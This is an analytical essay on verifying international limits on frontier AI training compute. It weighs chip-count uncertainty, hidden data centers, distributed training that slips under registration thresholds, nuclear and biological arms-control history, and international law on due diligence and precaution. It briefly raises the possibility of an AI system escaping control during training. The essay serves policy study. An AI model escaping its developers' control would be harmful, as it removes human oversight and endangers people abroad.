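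Five million is a realistic number for a single company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about that much, roughly a quarter of the world total. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute have at least 14 million together. For China, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, including about a million that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. The table shows how long 1% of each stock would take.

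| Stock (H100-equivalents) | 1% of it | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, 2.8 million | 28,000 | 10 days | 3.4 months | 34 months |
| Illustration, 5 million | 50,000 | 6 days | 2 months | 19 months |
| Five US companies, 14 million | 140,000 | 2 days | 3 weeks | 7 months |

A percentage is a poor way to set the standard, because a 1% error would hide about five times as many chips in the American stock as in the smaller Chinese one. If inspectors and governments needed a year to detect and respond to a violation, about 79,000 chips could stay hidden without undermining a limit of 10^27 FLOP. That is 2.8% of the Chinese stock but only 0.6% of the stock held by American companies. If they needed only 90 days but the limit were 10^25 FLOP, the number would be about 3,200 chips, or 0.1% of the Chinese stock and 0.02% of the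 American.

Public estimates are nowhere near this accurate. ChinaTalk is 90% confident that the Chinese figure lies between 1.8 and 4.8 million, so the true number could be 2 million above the central estimate, which is 25 times the largest error acceptable even under the 10^27 limit. Smuggling is one of the largest unknowns. After news broke of a plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk raised its estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. That increase of 72,000 is more than the state in the illustration was hiding. Converting chips to H100-equivalents adds some error too, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses their peak speed on paper, and Huawei's chips may not reach theirs in practice. An analyst in Beijing would have similar trouble estimating American companies' compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*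 (2026) puts the compute that Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025 between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

These estimates come from outsiders with no right to inspect anything. With a register and random checks, inspectors could count the declared chips almost exactly and would be uncertain only about undeclared ones. The United States could reduce some of that uncertainty without a treaty by requiring cloud companies to report which Chinese customers rent their chips, as ChinaTalk recommends. It would then learn a good deal about the million or so chips that China uses remotely.

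Searching for buildings provides a second check. Satellites can usually pick out sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000. A hidden site of 100,000 would reach 10^27 FLOP in nine or ten months, while one of 10,000 would take nearly eight years. Either could reach 10^25 within a month. The 10,000 detection threshold rests on a single study of public satellite images, so intelligence agencies may well do better.

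Longer training runs also allow more time for discovery. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a regime had a 10% chance each month of discovering a hidden site through a defector, a suspicious purchase or an inspection. The chance of discovery would be 86% over 19 months, but only about 2% over six days. The same fairly mediocre regime could therefore be a serious deterrent under a limit of 10^27 FLOP and nearly useless under a limit of 10^25.

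### Training spread over many sites

All this assumes that a large run needs a large site. Newer training methods weaken that assumption by letting groups of chips combine their results less often. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) modeled how efficient such training would be over ordinary internet connections and found that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using sites too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. Those rules include the 16-chip registration threshold in the draft treaty from MIRI, where Rahman works.

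The finding is less bleak than it sounds because distributed training wastes compute, increasingly so as runs get larger. In Rahman's model, a distributed run of 10^26 FLOP would produce an AI system only about as good as one trained efficiently with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data center. Rahman thinks this adjustment may be too harsh, and writes that distributed training could match current frontier models. But 2 × 10^25 FLOP is about a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4, so the model's results give that claim little support at the scales they cover. The largest published distributed run used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the precise figures above 10^26. The conclusion that distributed runs can cross the lower thresholds is much more secure.

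Rahman thinks compute governance can survive distributed training if it relies less on spotting large data centers. Distributed runs waste compute, so they need more chips in total than centralized ones, which makes a register covering most of the world's chips more valuable. Rahman also recommends registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed, and combining the register with whistleblower programs, inspections of suspected sites and ordinary intelligence work. Together these measures would make it possible to monitor distributed runs again, but satellites would be less help if the chip count turned out to be wrong.

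### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Even a perfect count would lose value over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. Rahman uses an estimate that pretraining, the main phase of training, becomes about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need a third of that next year and 10^25 in a little over four years. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to cut the limit each year to a third of its previous level, and the number of hidden chips they could tolerate would fall just as fast. With a year to respond, that number would fall from 79,000 to about 8,800 in two years, too few for satellites to reliably detect the site.

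A treaty might also slow research on better algorithms. MIRI's draft aims to stop that research, though Rahman assumes efficiency would still improve by 50% a year under it. At that rate, the tolerable number would take about five years to fall below 10,000. How long a compute limit remains enforceable therefore depends heavily on whether the agreement also slows research, which is much harder to inspect than chips.

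Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. For instance, they can have it attempt programming or mathematics problems and adjust its parameters to favor whatever worked. They can also let the finished model do more computation before it answers, which Daley notes can add capabilities without another training run. A limit that covers only the main run misses both methods. MIRI's draft treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training, but 1,000 H100s would reach that in about three days, so inspectors would have to watch fairly small clusters closely. A draft in *How to Catch a GPU* requires a license for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, regardless of the compute involved. Capabilities are closer than compute to what people are worried about, but inspectors would have to test the models themselves.

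A publication from the National Institute for Public Policy goes further and calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap, since AI is a general-purpose capability and the competition is over inputs such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy. But inspectors can count some of those inputs, just as the IAEA has for decades counted uranium, which can be used in power stations as well as weapons. The objection is stronger against assuming any fixed link between an input and the danger. Baker and colleagues concede that even if inspectors could prove that a model used less than a given amount of compute, somebody would still have to show that staying below that amount makes it safe. Daley answers this by treating a large run as a warning sign that deserves a closer look, and by changing what inspectors monitor as the technology changes.

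### More assurance, more exposure

If chip counts must be more accurate and thresholds must fall, inspectors will need more access, which exposes more secrets. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a threshold and let each other monitor them. To check a declared run, a monitor might ask how many chips it uses, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilize its compute, which sites do military work and how a leading company organizes its training.

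The problem is worst for technology with both civilian and military uses. Daley cites Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which compares missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and distinctive. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain many commercial secrets. An AI data center is as visible as a silo, but the work inside it, like a fermenter's, can be civilian or military and may involve commercial secrets.

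Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder to reach, because the same AI that helps inspectors recognize a forbidden run can extract secrets from the data they collect. It could combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images and hiring records to work out a company's research schedule. The inspected state also has to worry about what future systems might extract from stored data. So it restricts what it hands over, which leaves the other side less certain and more inclined to demand access.

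Domestic politics makes this worse. No measurement can determine how much remaining uncertainty is acceptable, so opponents of an agreement can always ask for more certainty. During the debates over a nuclear test ban, they correctly pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but they tended to assume that this would be easy. Governments also change the standard. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the Reagan administration replaced the 1970s requirement of "adequate" verification with a stricter test of "effective" verification, although Nitze's speech shows that verification could miss a hidden missile and still count as "effective". Disagreements about verification often conceal a disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all, as the preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification observes.

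Daley proposes a design rule called filterability rather than concluding that verification is hopeless. Under this rule, inspectors' equipment should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected party should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of that other information in six narrow verification tasks. Nobody has shown that this works across a whole regime against a hostile state, and no treaty can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

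Baker and colleagues are more optimistic. They found a plausible way to address every implementation problem they identified, and they rely on secure equipment to keep sensitive data from the inspectors. They would also limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so most researchers and businesses would be unaffected. Much of the equipment has not been built, but if it worked as they hope, inspectors could learn more without seeing more sensitive data, and Daley's cycle would be much weaker.

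A high limit would ease the conflict sooner. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing only at sites large enough to reach it within a year. Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, would be just large enough. At smaller sites, inspectors could count the chips and watch for links to other sites without examining the workloads. That would still reveal the location and size of data centers, but far fewer of the secrets that worry Daley. However, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would permit models trained with twice Grok 4's compute.

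Rivals can also test equipment together before they agree on any limit. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks an AI version would have to work in much shorter cycles, with chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists measuring what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. The first exercises could be unofficial.

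## What did states do when earlier weapons could not be verified?

Since 1945, governments have several times had to decide what to do about a dangerous new weapon without an agreed way to check what rivals were building, starting with the atomic bomb.

### The Baruch Plan

In September 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of American wartime science, warned that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. They thought only international agreements could prevent secret research and surprise attacks, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for international control made between July 1944 and June 1946.

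The official American plan grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. According to HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*, the report concluded that a ban enforced only by "inspection and similar police-like methods" would provide no security. The same uranium and reactors could serve power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have had to guess at a government's intentions. The report proposed that an international authority own the mines and the dangerous plants, so that any such plant in national hands would itself be a violation.

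Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days after Baruch presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states outlaw atomic weapons first and settle the controls afterwards.

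Each side proposed the order that suited it. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own program while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to disarm in return for a promise. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin's papers show that the Soviet position shifted somewhat. A scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether, and within a month Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies. But in August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash program to build the bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and knew that Truman wouldn't either.

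The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, and the Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949. Better inspection methods probably wouldn't have saved the plan, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was prepared to do without the weapon. The dispute over whether inspections or limits should come first could easily return with AI. If inspections came first, the United States would keep its lead in compute while China revealed its data centers.

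### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, the US Atomic Energy Commission considered a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". The commission told Truman in a memorandum that one such bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more (U.S. State Department, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). It had already consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949) under Robert Oppenheimer. None of the members at the meeting supported an all-out effort, although they thought one had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years.

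Six of the eight wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the hydrogen bomb. They believed that its danger to humanity far outweighed any military advantage, because its power had no inherent limit and using it would mean slaughtering civilians on a vast scale. In response to the argument that the Soviets might build it anyway, they wrote that an American program wouldn't deter a Soviet one, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets ever used a hydrogen bomb.

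The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed that the president declare it wrong to develop the bomb and invite all nations to pledge not to. They thought the pledge could work "even without control machinery", because a rival would have to test the weapon and others would very probably detect the test. They had good reason to expect detection, since American aircraft had collected debris from the Soviet atomic test only weeks before.

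Supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought it would be built anyway. Edward Teller, its leading advocate among the physicists, had told Fermi in 1945 that if the weapon was possible, Americans could delay it only by some years. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official involved in the decision, later recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could build it, was told they could, and concluded that there was no choice. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that work on all atomic weapons would go on "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved", according to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950).

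People who would scale up AI until a verifiable regime exists make much the same argument as Truman. No government has ever achieved the international control he described. The first treaty in the series limiting American and Soviet arsenals, SALT I, came in 1972, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

It is harder to say whether the committee's advice would have been safe. The American lead seems to have been longer than the nine months between the American test of a hydrogen device in November 1952 and the Soviet announcement of one in August 1953. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), the Soviet device was really a large boosted fission bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a design corresponding to the American one three years after the American test. The United States also exploded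 a pure fission bomb of about 500 kilotons in November 1952, which was more powerful than the Soviet device. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee had been basically correct.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, was less hopeful about restraint. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin would have taken an American decision to hold back as a trick or a sign of weakness. If so, a pledge wouldn't have stopped the Soviet program. But the majority's case required only that the United States could tolerate coming second. With a large atomic arsenal, it probably could have waited for evidence of a Soviet test at modest risk, although nobody can check what would have happened.

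### The test ban

Governments tried an unverified halt to nuclear testing in 1958. That summer an international conference of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations, with inspections where needed, could verify a ban on all tests. The Soviet Union had already announced that it would stop testing if others did. President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31 and to negotiate a treaty. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) recounts that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then went almost three years without a full-scale nuclear test. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

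Some American officials had worried about secret Soviet testing, but on August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union publicly announced that it was resuming tests. Within a week, after three Soviet explosions, President Kennedy ordered underground tests. American atmospheric tests followed in April 1962. The four nuclear powers conducted a record 178 tests in 1962. A Soviet diplomat explained that Moscow couldn't let the United States keep its lead in weapons development, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a history of the negotiations.

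A large series of nuclear tests takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists were almost certainly getting ready while their diplomats were still negotiating. An AI pause would have the same weakness if it covered only training. A state could spend the pause building data centers and buying chips, then start a very large training run on the day it withdrew.

Meanwhile, the diplomats argued about inspections. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to places with suspicious readings. An American participant recalled in a diplomatic oral history (ADST, 2016) that his side would accept no plan without such visits. In August 1960 the Soviets offered three inspections a year, while the Americans had suggested 20, according to a chronology in Time. The Soviets withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that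 the West wanted to send spies.

In December 1962 Khrushchev renewed his offer to allow two or three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, partly because of a misunderstanding. Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered to accept two to four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and no interpreter had been present. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven.

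Daley points out in War on the Rocks that neither three nor seven inspections was a scientifically derived number. American experts disagreed about how many were necessary. The two sides narrowed the gap from seventeen inspections to four without reaching an agreement, and in July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out even one. He compared American assurances that inspectors wouldn't spy to a cat promising to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon.

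The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and finished it in ten days. It banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. Kennedy had already promised in June not to test in the atmosphere as long as others didn't. His promise was conditional, like the 1958 one, but it was much easier to check and soon became part of the treaty.

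The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, its main purpose. But testing continued underground for three more decades, and Kennedy had won the support of American military leaders by promising an aggressive underground program. Kimball and Boese add that public pressure for a complete ban weakened once the most visible explosions had stopped. An AI agreement that limited only the largest training runs would carry a similar risk. Even if it were enforceable and worth having, developers could move their effort into methods that inspectors couldn't see, and politicians could lose interest in the rest of the problem.

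### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, without waiting for a treaty, President Nixon renounced all biological warfare, confined American research to defensive work such as vaccines, and asked the Defense Department for plans to dispose of its stocks. He said the effects of such weapons could be unpredictable and uncontrollable. Government advisers also doubted that the weapons added much to an arsenal that already included nuclear bombs. Some outside scientists warned that American research would mainly help poorer countries acquire a means of mass killing, because biological weapons were comparatively cheap.

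Nixon also backed a British proposal for an international ban. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the real cause but couldn't prove it, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged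 it only in 1992.

Soviet scientists didn't trust the American promise either. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said he believed there was a secret American program until he visited American sites in 1991. Nixon's decision was sincere, but without inspections it did little to reassure the people it might have influenced.

The United States still lost very little by renouncing biological weapons. Its own military didn't much value them, it kept its nuclear deterrent, and it didn't go back to making them when it learned of the Soviet program. The convention was a much worse deal for anyone who treated a Soviet signature as evidence of Soviet behavior. Governments later tried to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Daley mentions disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, all of which would also arise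 in negotiations about AI.

### Missile treaties with inspections

Technology made some agreements possible. By 1972 both superpowers could count missile silos by satellite, and SALT I relied on that instead of inspectors. But on-site inspection was already an old technique when the Soviet government changed its attitude to it in the 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce tension and military spending, and accepted visits that earlier leaders had called espionage.

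The 1987 INF Treaty banned intermediate-range missiles and was the first to eliminate a whole category of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. They verified this with satellites and five types of on-site inspection, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

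The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the ban, and Russia made accusations of its own. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and six years later Russia said it no longer felt bound by its own moratorium on deploying such missiles, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Russia exits nuclear treaty with U.S* (2025). The treaty had depended on both sides' continued consent, which inspectors could not preserve.

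New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia later refused to restart them. In 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to keep to the limits. The United States detected no large breach, but for three consecutive years it reported that it couldn't confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. So satellites and other intelligence could still give some warning of a large buildup, but they couldn't replace inspectors for counting the warheads on missiles.

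New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally answered (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). A few days later Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, which, as in 1958, was conditional restraint without inspections.

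Putin joined Trump and Xi for nuclear arms talks in Shenzhen on November 19. The three leaders promised dialogue but announced no concrete agreement, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no reason to expect formal talks to begin soon, Sputnik reported in *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026).

China insists that the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 warheads each, must make deep cuts before it limits its own arsenal of more than 600. If it took the same view of compute, it would expect American companies to cut back first. China has never joined a treaty limiting strategic nuclear arms, so the United States' long experience of inspections with Moscow may not apply easily to China. Shih and colleagues look instead for lessons in past cooperation between the United States and China.

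The treaties with inspections achieved a great deal while they lasted. The world's nuclear stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, though much of that decline was due to the end of the Cold War. The treaties are good evidence that hostile states can let inspectors into their most sensitive military sites. Their history also suggests that a government shouldn't wait for perfect equipment before negotiating, because in 1987 political change did more than any invention to make inspection possible.

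### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The clearest difference is that AI is useful in civilian life, which makes it more like atomic energy in 1946 than the hydrogen bomb. The 1949 committee wanted the government to announce that the hydrogen bomb had no known or foreseen peaceful use, so a country that gave it up would have lost nothing in peacetime. A country that stopped scaling AI would lose revenue, and perhaps medical and scientific advances. Nixon could abandon biological weapons and keep vaccine research, but the same large training run may produce both a better research assistant and a better tool for breaking into networks.

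Private companies build most frontier AI. Truman could settle the hydrogen bomb question with one order to a government agency, but a president who wanted to stop scaling would have to restrain several companies with investors, customers and foreign offices. Complete secrecy is harder in the private sector because companies advertise their models and hire each other's staff. Still, a state can hide weapons work behind a civilian business, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat.

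A finished model is very easy to copy. One with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at common precision, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could watch crews destroy missiles and count what remained, but no inspector can confirm that a state has deleted every copy of a model. Warheads are much easier to account for, yet even of those Trump remarked in Shenzhen that once a country has nuclear weapons, "it's very hard not to have them". An AI treaty would therefore have to stop the dangerous training run before it happens, which would make it more like a test ban than a missile treaty.

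The risk of theft also weakens the case for scaling up alone. Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still needed years to produce the plutonium. A rival that stole a model's parameters would need only enough chips to run it, so the leading developer might be paying to develop its rival's next model.

Fermi and Rabi's pledge depended on tests being detectable and on having an adequate means of retaliation. Bomb tests scattered evidence through the atmosphere, but a developer can train and evaluate an AI model without any public event. It is also uncertain whether a state with the second-best AI could retaliate adequately, as the United States could have with atomic bombs. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on rough equality and on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. If a lead in AI might become permanent, the leader has much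 less reason to accept monitoring. But if both sides expect leads to be small and temporary, each could benefit from being warned of the other's large training runs, even without a cap on them.

A hydrogen bomb in storage does little harm unless somebody uses it or has an accident, so arguments about nuclear weapons dwell on use. The World Court's 1996 opinion concerned their threat or use, and moral critics of deterrence asked whether a state may threaten a massacre it must never carry out. An AI developer might lose control of a system during training or testing, before anyone had decided to use it. The closest precedents are the fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, which harmed people without any attack.

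The United States could expect its own hydrogen bombs to deter a Soviet attack, but a second AI project wouldn't deter an accident in the first. Unless the second project produced better safety methods or a working defense, it would mainly add another place where an accident could happen.

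## Does international law let a state build frontier AI without a treaty?

Lawyers usually take the 1927 *Lotus* case to mean that a state may do whatever no rule of international law forbids. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people on the Turkish ship died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and France objected that international law gave Turkey no right to do so. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey by its president's casting vote. The judges reasoned that states are independent, so nobody may presume restrictions on them.

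The same default covers weapons. The United States had cited Nicaragua's military build-up to justify supporting rebels there. In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice rejected that argument, holding that no rule limits any state's armaments unless that state has accepted the rule, by treaty or otherwise. No government has accepted a limit on training compute, so neither the United States nor China breaks a rule simply by training the largest model yet.

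A state can have legal duties about an activity even if no treaty mentions it. Courts and tribunals have applied general rules about harming other countries and protecting human life to smelters, minefields and rubbish tips, though the rules mention none of these. The legal dispute is about whether these rules also cover frontier AI and, if so, how much they require of states.

### Harm to other countries

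The rule about cross-border harm began with a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that sent fumes into Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may permit such a use of its territory when the injury is serious and the evidence clear. In 1949, in the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters. The court ruled that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it didn't find that Albania had laid them.

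The International Court of Justice set out the modern rule most fully in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. The Court took that wording from its 2010 judgment in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. It held that the duty covers global harm, even when many states contribute and nobody can easily isolate one state's share. It thus rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct pollution across a border.

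The standard is due diligence, so a state has to take proper care to prevent harm but doesn't have to succeed. How much care is needed depends on the probability and severity of the harm combined. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of experts that drafts rules for states, wrote in its 2001 articles on prevention that the relevant risks include a low probability of disastrous harm. On that approach, a government couldn't dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe merely because it thought one unlikely. The required care also grows with a state's wealth and expertise, which would hold the United States and China to a demanding standard.

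Due diligence requires a state to pass and enforce rules, follow current technical standards, seek out scientific information, assess risks beforehand, and notify and consult other states when a serious risk could reach them. For a large training run, that might mean licensing the developer, testing the model for dangerous abilities during training, and warning other governments about what the tests find. A state can breach the procedural duties even if no one proves significant harm. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road along a border river without first assessing the environmental risk, although Nicaragua hadn't proved that the road caused it significant harm.

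A government still has this duty when private companies train the models. Some states used the role of private companies to make a similar argument about greenhouse gases, but the International Court of Justice said that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate companies, whether or not they acted on the state's behalf.

A military purpose does not remove the duty either. The Court recognized the obligation to respect other states' environment in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

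These rules apply less clearly to frontier AI than to a smelter. The Court has worded the duty as one to protect the environment, but an AI system that shut down foreign hospitals would mainly harm people. The Corfu Channel rule is broader, since it forbids a state from knowingly letting anyone use its territory against the rights of other states. The Commission's articles also cover harm to people and property, but only if it results from an activity's physical consequences, and states have never turned the articles into a treaty. Apart from its emissions, training a model has no physical effect on anyone abroad. The harm would come later, if the model escaped or somebody misused it.

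According to Just Security, an online journal of law and security, international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow the development of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The "arguably" seems about right, because a government can still dispute the duty before a disaster, though a court would probably find afterward that it had applied all along.

The 2025 opinion plainly covers only one part of frontier AI, its electricity. A one-gigawatt data center that runs on natural gas emits more than 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the Court wants states to assess the largest individual projects that add to emissions. So a government probably has to assess the gas turbines that power such a data center, though a duty to assess the AI model itself is only arguable.

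### From precaution to a duty to regulate

Due diligence depends on the size of a risk, and experts disagree widely about the risk from AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must regulate it anyway. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Many AI researchers believe the technology could destroy humanity. In a 2022 survey, more than a third thought it could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Others doubt that the threat exists at all.
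2. The precautionary principle is meant for such disagreements. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.
3. The principle began in environmental law but has spread to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. It is now a general principle of international law, so it also covers AI.
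4. It obliges states to act and doesn't merely permit them to. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated precaution as part of due diligence, and held that a state may not disregard plausible indications of a risk.
5. The right to life gives this duty its content and gives victims somewhere to complain. States must protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from companies, which have no direct obligations under human rights law.
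6. States must therefore assess the risk of extinction from AI, pass laws to reduce it, supervise the developers and cooperate with one another.

The claim that precaution is a general principle of international law is the weakest part of the argument. In 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel, ruling on European restrictions on genetically modified crops, noted that lawyers were still debating the question and that no international court had settled it. In 2025 the International Court of Justice went further and accepted that precaution guides states in deciding how much care to take. But it added "where applicable", and it was again discussing the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite respected scholars who think the principle applies well beyond the environment, and one who thinks it doesn't.

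It is also unclear whether precaution obliges a state to do anything. On a weaker reading, it only justifies a state that chooses to act, and gives nobody a claim against a reckless government. It would still help a cautious government that banned a foreign AI model on safety grounds and faced a complaint from the exporting country. That government could rely on a respectable minority of scientists, which the WTO's appeal judges accepted as a basis for policy in a dispute over asbestos.

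A stronger version of precaution would make developers prove that their systems are safe. Druzin and colleagues favor this because developers have most of the information. Judge Weeramantry made the same point about France in 1995, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against French nuclear tests. But Weeramantry was dissenting, and in the pulp mills case the Court declined to read precaution as shifting the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues admit that the idea doesn't yet have enough international support. They also apply it when AI products go on the market, which would be too late if the danger arose during training.

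Critics object that regulation would sacrifice guaranteed benefits to avoid a speculative harm. One reply is that the Rio Declaration asks for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, and doesn't require governments to show that the benefits exceed the costs. Another is that even Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of precaution, accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability.

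That is a good answer to someone worried about economic growth, but a weaker one to a government that fears a rival's unchecked AI, because that government can also point to an uncertain catastrophe. A state can't use precaution alone to decide which of two catastrophes to avoid. Precaution does suggest that the state should investigate whether its own scaling reduces the danger from its rival, rather than assume that it does.

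Martin and Kelly, in *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan*, apply the same principle to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability in all areas. They want a narrow treaty on the conditions under which developers build frontier models, which might require sealed facilities like the laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens. They concede that verification would be far harder than for nuclear weapons. So even lawyers who are confident that precaution applies to AI use it to argue for rules and negotiations, without claiming that states must halt in the meantime.

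### The right to life

The argument is stronger if it starts from human rights law and does not depend on the legal status of precaution. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone from being arbitrarily deprived of life. In 2019, the UN committee that monitors the Covenant said that states must use due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and may violate the right even if nobody dies.

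The European Court of Human Rights requires states to regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. One of its leading cases concerned a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip, which buried nearby homes after experts had warned the authorities. Applied to frontier data centers, these requirements would amount to a licensing system for AI. They don't depend on whether precaution is a general principle of law.

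But when the threat is to a particular person, the European court asks whether the authorities knew of a "real and immediate risk", and few people could show such a risk from AI. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing the case of the Torres Strait Islanders, in which the UN committee considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. The committee found that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders, but not their right to life, partly because it still had time to protect them. A government racing ahead with AI could also argue that it still has time, though this argument would weaken with each more capable model.

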